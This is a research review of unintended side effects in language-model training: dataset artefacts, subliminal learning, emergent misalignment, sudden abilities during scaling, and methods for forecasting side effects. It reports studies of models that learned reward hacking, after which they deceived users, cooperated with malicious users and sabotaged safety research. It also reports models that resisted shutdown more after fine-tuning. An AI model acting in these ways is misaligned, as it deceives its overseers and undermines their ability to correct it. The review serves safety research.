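The same ambiguity arises in ordinary post-training, where nobody is trying to produce a side effect. Developers assemble the data from many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can tie the behaviour to an incidental feature of the dataset that taught it. The main evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published all its post-training data.

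| What the data contained | What the finished model did |
|---|---|
| The word "elucidate" about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Wrote code in reply to formally worded requests that did not ask for it |
| 220 examples, out of about 940,000, about who made the model | Sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models |
| A mathematics dataset with many questions in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many answers that used a software tool | Pretended to use the tool 50% more often when questions contained LaTeX, and got more of them wrong |
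| About 250 examples that denied false claims about who invented something | Denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |

Murray and colleagues tested the last of these by retraining the model. Removing the 250 examples made it less likely to deny true claims, and so did adding examples in which it accepted true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so reducing the side effect did not require giving up the intended behaviour. The 250 examples came from a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out that whole dataset also reduced unwarranted denials. These retraining results are stronger evidence than the word counts, which show only that a feature and a behaviour occurred together.

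Newer commercial models have similar quirks. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for such failures. Of its 75 best finds for each model, 52% were genuine unwarranted contradictions for Haiku 4.5, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the tool looks for failures, these figures are a poor guide to how often users would meet one. The causes are unconfirmed because the training data is private.

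### Traits passed through numbers

In the examples so far, a person who knew what to look for could find the relevant pattern in the data. In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the trait the model acquires. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

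The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The formula for ΔB suggests why. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it chooses, because the same weights help produce both. A student with the same weights has the same link, so training it to match the numbers can also shift its answers about animals. In a different model, the weights that affect those numbers may not affect its answers about animals.

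Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning often fails. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are narrow grids of numbers, α controls the size of the addition, and r, the rank, limits its complexity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. A liking for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1.

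The system prompt mattered as well. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at rank 32. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts each tell the model that it is the assistant named.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
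| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, because the prompt used in testing affects how often any student mentions wolves. Only the students trained with the Qwen prompt mentioned wolves often when tested with it, but the three groups hardly differed when tested with no prompt. When the researchers switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. The student had therefore learned something closer to "in this context, favour this animal" than to a general preference.

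Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, and their evidence supports this for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights. Developers also commonly use LoRA, so an effect that depends on it could still matter to them.

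Other experiments have extended the effect beyond numbers, with mixed success. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model paraphrased ordinary text, and two of five traits passed to the student strongly, two weakly and one not measurably. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores, even though the student trains only on its own outputs. This resembles the goblin case, in which a reward carried an unintended preference.

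The student does not always acquire the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training could raise the probability of a related trait instead. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent images as closer to the teacher's subject, such as owls. This happened even if the teacher hated the subject. But students named crimson as their favourite colour only 3% of the time when their teacher hated it, compared with 65% when their teacher loved it. The numbers can apparently pass on the subject more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it.

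### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before any of its tests can fail. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to do this can become broadly misaligned. They gave a model information about possible cheats, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to have better goals than it had stated in its reasoning. When the researchers used it in Claude Code to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

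When the system prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. It resembles the teaching control for insecure code, since in both cases the model still learns the bad behaviour, but with an innocent explanation.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating, and hinted at the cheats in the system prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores, which averaged ten measures such as deceiving users and framing a colleague, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. With a prompt that called cheating aligned behaviour, the scores were about as low as those of models that had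 never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the innocent explanation beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents which explained that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Its stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. Another model was trained on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and it gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

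Not all replications have succeeded. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the four open models they used learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and tests. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked the model to cheat, even though that prompt should have protected it. However, Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low, and the uncertainty too great, to conclude much about the prompts.

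An innocent explanation in the training prompt can also become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts with a prompt about adopting unexpected characters, most copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that prompt, but did so in nearly all their answers with it. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described it as an evil assistant, then tested it with harmless prompts. One of these closely resembled the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, and it produced especially high rates of misalignment. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. Nothing suggests that Grok had this kind of training, but the experiment shows that whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the model's weights.

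### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three families of models, including in a model with only half a billion weights. In that work, 99% of answers were coherent, up from 67% in earlier work. Researchers mainly disagree about how much the effect depends on details of the data and tests, and about what explains it.

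In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that the changes narrow training causes in unrelated behaviour are brittle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second stage, just 40 safe examples appeared to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the third. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the third stage.

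This is good evidence that a superficial property of the data can produce a misleading result. But the misleading result was the quick, lasting cure, and the misalignment itself appeared in every version of the experiment. Rao and colleagues used one model, and their results do not show that the original effect is an artefact. Tests can also give misleading results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless examples prevents the effect. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test questions, because lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment.

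Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, accept that emergent misalignment is real but argue that it is ordinary learning from data. They took 822 prompts from real chats and used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models' answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

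The format of the examples mattered too. When the researchers rewrote the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

These results suggest that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how regular the pattern is for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer that gave the best result. Adding a random token or two to a question could also greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance from the training data barely predicted these shifts.

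Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. Models that had merely been told to be evil showed no consistent link between harmfulness and distance from the training data, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. This is evidence against a persona that appears equally in all contexts. It is weaker evidence against one that appears mainly in familiar contexts, as in the model that misbehaved when a question mentioned the sea, because such a persona would also produce more harmful answers close to the training data.

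"Misalignment" may also be too broad a label for what changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 80% gives a Δ of 0.5, because the rise is 20 points out of a possible 40. The table shows average shifts for four of the models.

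| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and those models showed almost no shift. This strongly suggests that the bad answers cause the change, rather than fine-tuning in general. But some of Ministral's shift may not be misalignment, since its scores on tests of ability also fell, by 6.7 percentage points. LoRA left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain why that model seemed immune.

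A single misalignment rate hides much of this variety. Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight standard questions. Their scores on at least one behaviour typically differed by 0.28, four times what random sampling would explain. Training on insecure code, the first known cause of emergent misalignment, produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, but still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

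The benchmark included only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. Results can vary widely between training runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then told them to be funny when roleplaying. Some copies never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers.

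## Do new behaviours appear suddenly?

Developers also change how a model behaves by making it larger or training it for longer. They can forecast the average improvement well, but particular behaviours are much harder to predict. Some are absent through a series of increasingly large models, or through much of a training run, and then appear within a short interval.

### Forecasting the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to small, cheap models and use it to predict the loss of a large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, written here with simpler symbols:

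L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many weights roughly halves the second term, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2.

Marin, an open research project, tested such a forecast on Delphi, a series of language models that it trained with a single recipe. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team registered its forecast in advance for the largest model, which has 25 billion weights. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute (arithmetic) than training the model.

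An accurate forecast of the loss can miss a new skill, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. *Meta Models* (2026) puts the average error of the Delphi team's forecasts for seven larger training runs at 0.0182, which is 40 times as large as that fall.

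Many sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns skills in separate units, possibly learning each one abruptly. Some units matter more often than others, so the model learns them at different times and the total loss falls steadily.

Scores on particular tests are less regular than the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped, showed no trend, or got worse over part or all of the range. Some of this irregularity depends on how researchers set up the study. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

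### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities they called emergent. By their definition, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

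Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Fully correct answers |
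|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between 50% and 70%, but its score hardly moves. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 99%, raises the score by 55 points. At 50%, the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, so the developer would see no sign of progress.

Schaeffer's argument implies that developers can remedy the problem by scoring each step or tracking the probability of the right answer. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, since a program with one broken line in ten may not run. The argument also leaves some cases unexplained. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal activity.

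Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so one of two neighbouring sizes may simply have been lucky. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated this with 200 random seeds at each size. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The average score at a given size is

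average = q · S + (1 − q) · F

where q is the share of models that succeed, and S and F are the average scores of the successful and failing groups. To take some invented numbers, let S be 90% and F be 5%. If a larger size raises q from 40% to 60%, the average rises from 39% to 56%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see 5% followed by 90%.

In the experiment, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful models first appeared, but most models did not succeed until they were larger. Successful and unsuccessful models still formed two distinct groups under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created the split.

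Zhao and colleagues also found that copies of a language model fell into two groups. They randomised the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model 80 times on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, about what guessing would give. Copies of a model three times the size consistently reached that level. Much of the jump therefore came from learning to answer with a letter, which is little evidence of what the model knows. Retraining a finished model is only a rough substitute for training one from scratch.

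### Predicting abilities before they show

If every small model scores zero on a test, a forecaster has no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues solve this problem by giving the models help. One method shows a model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the solution with some words hidden. A third adds the token scores of a stronger "teacher" model to the model's own. Weak models then get some questions right, and the researchers fit one formula to scale and help together. Leaving out some terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

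accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's training compute or its number of weights, H is the amount of help, and the researchers fit the three values of b. In this formula, extra help has the same effect as extra scale. To forecast how a large model will perform without help, they enter its C and set H to zero.

The researchers fitted the formula to small Delphi models, using a teacher that had seen the solutions. Their forecast of the largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, although that model had used at least 1,000 times as much compute as any model in the fit. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Barez and colleagues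 describe an older method, which fine-tunes small models on a task so that the ability appears sooner. Researchers have used it to predict whether an ability will appear in models with up to four times as much compute.

The hinted forecasts were much more accurate when the researchers had several training runs to average. With only one run at each scale, the mean error for Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The forecasts also require a test with worked solutions, so developers can use them only for abilities they already have in mind. OpenAI could not have used them to predict the goblins, because nobody had thought to test for those.

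Developers have a similar problem when they choose a pretrained model to turn into a coding agent, because most models cannot operate the necessary tools before post-training. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took successful work by stronger agents and found the step at which each program first passed its tests. They gave pretrained models everything before that step. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the successful step and whether it could produce a working step itself.

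The rankings of ten pretrained models closely matched the rankings of their post-trained versions, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. The correlation for a popular test of writing short functions was −0.39. Ten models is a small sample, and a ranking does not show how good the best model will be. But the result suggests that part of an agent's later ability can already be measured when its score on complete tasks is near zero.

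### Abrupt changes during training

Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model trains. A well-studied example involves induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After the tokens A B C A B, an induction head makes C more likely. It depends on another attention head (one of the units that make up an attention step) in an earlier layer. This previous-token head adds to each token's row a record of the token before it, so the row for C records that it follows B. The induction head at the second B uses that record to find C and raises the score of C as the next token.

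Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefited from earlier text by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. Barez and colleagues report that this measure changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in this way, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the heads cause the ability.

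The previous-token head forms first, so it can give advance warning of the new behaviour. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models learned to continue repeated sequences, typically 975 steps (about 15% of the training run) after the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold. A rule based on the loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the models learned to do this, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

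The length of the warning depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. The ratio was steadier:

step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step at which the warning appears

A warning at step 5,000 implies that the ability will appear at about step 5,950. Howe fixed the forecasting rules before testing them on three new set-ups, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 24 of 25 runs.

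An internal warning can also be false. Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for something other than continuing repeated sequences, then trained ten models that could not learn to continue them. All ten triggered the warning. The false warnings stopped when Howe also required an early sign of the ability in the model's predictions.

In Pythia, a public series of language models, the previous-token head had formed after about 1 billion tokens of training, when the models could barely continue a repeated sequence. They could do so by the next saved version, at about 2 billion tokens. The smallest model later lost some of this ability, so abilities can also fade during training.

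Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all evidence for such early signs comes from looking back over finished runs. Howe's forecasts are an exception, but they concern tiny models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood.

### Grokking

Grokking is a more extreme case of sudden change. A network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle those as well. The usual example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

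In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network that had grokked this task did its sums. It used trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

These suit clock arithmetic because angles, like hours, return to the start after a full turn. The researchers knew the finished method, so they could look for its beginnings in earlier versions of the network. According to Barez and colleagues, the general method grew gradually over the long period when accuracy on new examples stayed near chance. Accuracy then jumped as the network completed the method and lost the parts that stored memorised answers.

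One explanation involves weight decay, a training method that pushes weights towards zero. If the general method can produce the same answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, weight decay gradually shifts the model towards it. The timing may differ in large language models. Grokking experiments typically train on a small dataset many times over, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown their numerical results to hold for large-scale pretraining. Researchers also had to know the finished method to use Nanda's measure, so it could not have helped them predict an ability that nobody understood.

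### The same score, different behaviour

Training can also produce models that have almost the same test score but behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On another test, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

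The copies that did badly had apparently learned a shortcut, treating a sentence as implied if all its words appeared in the other one. Few training examples contradict this shortcut, so a model can learn it and still fit the data well. The two-weight model of bad code could also fit its data in more than one way.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. With three layers, models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because, by chance, they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

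### Learning rates at the edge

A tiny change in the learning rate can decide whether training works at all. Take a single weight w with a loss of ½w². Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − η:

w ← (1 − η)w

At a learning rate of 1.99, the weight changes sign at every step but shrinks by 1%, so after 1,000 steps it is almost zero. At 2.01, it grows by 1% at every step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times its original size. The boundary here is a single number, 2, so anyone can tell in advance which learning rates will work.

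In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein found a far more complicated boundary between the settings that trained a network successfully and those that made training diverge. The network had only 272 weights, with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers, and each image of the results covered nearly 17 million combinations of the two rates. The boundary was fractal, which means that magnifying it kept revealing new detail, even as the scale shrank by a factor of more than ten billion. Close to such a boundary, a change far too small to matter elsewhere can turn a successful run into a failed one. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that even a very simple loss function can have a fractal boundary if its surface is rough enough.

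*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reported a similar boundary in a transformer with 95,973 weights. This evidence is weaker. Torkamandi counted a run as successful only if its losses met fixed cut-offs, so two nearly identical runs on either side of a cut-off would get opposite labels. In some regions, the boundary's fractal dimension was about 1.98, close to the 2 that random speckle would give.

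Both experiments measured whether training succeeded, not how the finished models behaved. Away from the boundary, small changes in the learning rate do not make training fail. But developers cannot always stay far from the boundary because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, the best settings are often near it.

### Larger models

Nobody has mapped this boundary for a large model, because one detailed image would take millions of training runs. Smaller experiments suggest that a model's loss becomes less sensitive to its settings as the model grows. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for models with 134 million. These models are all tiny by current standards, but the trend is encouraging for developers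 who worry about getting a setting slightly wrong.

Larger models do not always behave more consistently after fine-tuning. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Pretraining may be more consistent. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of pretraining runs with different random seeds in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

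The effect of the seed is mostly unknown for the largest models because repeating their training costs too much. Even the Delphi series includes only one run at its largest scale. A developer with a single finished model cannot tell which of its behaviours would have differed with another seed.

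## Can side effects be predicted in advance?

Developers usually discover side effects by training a model and testing it, or by releasing it and hearing from users. A forecast made before training would give them time to change the data. Ideally, it would give both the direction of an effect (whether the model will do something more or less often) and its size. But somebody has to think of a behaviour before anyone can forecast how it will change. Existing methods predict direction best, size less well, and effects that nobody has thought of worst.

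### Guessing from the examples

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen known cases to test forecasts on. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) added 6,575 more. The team, from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used automated searches to find small datasets that resemble ordinary post-training data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. One dataset includes questions about thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After a small model was fine-tuned on it, five of the model's 80 test answers showed some sign of encouraging self-harm.

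The team then tested whether people could predict such effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each prediction, they chose one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They saw ten of the dataset's 150 examples and could open the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did the same task three times per dataset.

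| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the effect the dataset was meant to have | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight effects it actually had | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The second row uses lenient scoring because Ye and colleagues found, after the study, that all 64 datasets had at least one effect besides the intended one. Under strict scoring, a researcher could name a real side effect and get no credit. The datasets had about four of the eight effects on average, so a random guess is right about half the time under lenient scoring.

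The lenient scoring has its own problem, which is that some effects are very common. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown more, possibly because fine-tuning made it more willing to discuss the subject at all. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored 67%, beating the researchers without reading a single example. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from this answer:

| GPT-5.6 Sol's 192 predictions | Number |
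|---|---|
| Named the intended effect | 110 |
| Named resisting shutdown, which was a real but unintended effect | 44 |
| Named another real but unintended effect | 12 |
| Wrong | 26 |

The strict scores are therefore a better measure of skill, and the model still did far better than the researchers on them. The comparison slightly favoured the model, which received every example and a fuller definition of each behaviour, while the researchers typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and opened the extra examples in about a third of cases. The researchers probably beat chance, but only by about 8 points under the strict scoring and 13 under the lenient one.

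Neither set of scores shows how predictable side effects are in general. The searches favoured datasets whose effects AI judges failed to anticipate, so the whole collection is unusually hard. Ye and colleagues also chose the 64 datasets according to how many of three GPT-5.6 models had already identified the intended effect. For each behaviour, they took two datasets for each possible number of correct models, from zero to three. This fixed the three models' average accuracy at 50% in advance. The 57% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with more reasoning effort therefore depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

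Developers could also train a model specifically to predict side effects. As an example, Ye and colleagues cite *Alignment forecasting*, a September 2026 post by Chen, Lee and colleagues on predicting misalignment from training data. Using a bigger general-purpose model may not be enough, since the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models was not consistently the best at these predictions.

### Does the same data have the same effect?

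A forecast based on the data alone can work only if the data has similar effects whenever someone trains a model on it. Ye and colleagues had found all their datasets by fine-tuning one model with 1.7 billion weights. When they fine-tuned five other models, with between one and 14 billion weights, 72% of the datasets had the same effect in all five. That share was 84% for datasets whose effect all three GPT-5.6 models had predicted, and 53% for those whose effect all three had missed. So the effects that are hardest to predict are also the most likely to depend on the model.

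The 72% may be too high. The researchers counted an effect if a model showed the behaviour significantly more after fine-tuning than before. But they later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass this test for some behaviours. Part of the agreement between models may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the particular datasets.

For a second release of the collection, the researchers set a stricter standard, comparing each dataset with 40 random samples of ordinary post-training data. They then fine-tuned the original model again on each of 540 datasets that had met this standard, and only 66% met it a second time.

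The effects that disappeared in the second round of training were mostly weak, and the scores from the two rounds were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96. Some datasets had probably passed the cut-off by luck the first time. For weak effects, a forecaster would do better to predict the average score over several training runs than whether one run will pass a cut-off.

### How traits move together

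Another way to test forecasts is to ask how training a model on one trait will change its other traits. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a public contest of this kind. A research group fine-tuned a model to show more of each of 24 traits, and separately to show less of each, and measured all 24 traits every time, which gave 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152 results. Before the group published them, entrants could submit either predicted numbers or a written theory, which Claude then converted into numbers.

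Predictions were scored by rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted changes with the order of the real ones. A perfect ordering would score 1, but noise in the measurements put the practical maximum at 0.85. An entry called Quine left 672 predictions blank, and it came first with 0.36 if the blanks are ignored. If each blank counts as a prediction of no change, Quine scored 0.28 and a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30.

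All 16 entries did better than chance, so people have some idea of which traits go together. But the best scores were less than half the practical maximum. A developer using these forecasts to decide which traits to check first would save some effort but still miss many of the larger changes.

### Using the model's activations

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects by looking inside the model, which the contest entrants did not need to do. They used the activations that the training examples produce in a model before it has trained on them. As in the subliminal learning experiments, each dataset was meant to give the model a preference that the examples did not mention, such as a liking for pandas.

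The method runs the original model on the n training examples and records its activations at the last token of each, hᵢ. It then averages them:

h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

When the researchers ask the original model a test question, such as its favourite animal, they add this average to the activations a in each layer:

a′ = a + α · h̄

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the examples have something in common that favours pandas, the average may push the model's answers in the same direction as training would. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject.

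| Subject of the dataset | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close, but the Reagan forecast missed most of the effect. The method also underestimated the effect in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It predicted that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, and after fine-tuning 63.4% did. Still, even a rough warning is an improvement, because a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in any of the datasets.

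The method predicted that fine-tuning on the special dataset would raise the model's preference for New York City, but the preference fell. A control experiment suggests that this was because fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the preference, from 75.8% to 0.8%. The special dataset left it slightly higher than the control did, as predicted, but the method missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

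The choice of α makes the forecasts look better than they are. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet trained the model cannot know which value is best. A larger α would not have fixed the Reagan forecast. In a separate test on 64 of the examples, the share of answers naming Reagan rose to 19.6% at α = 2, then fell to 10.8% at α = 3 as the model's output became nonsense.

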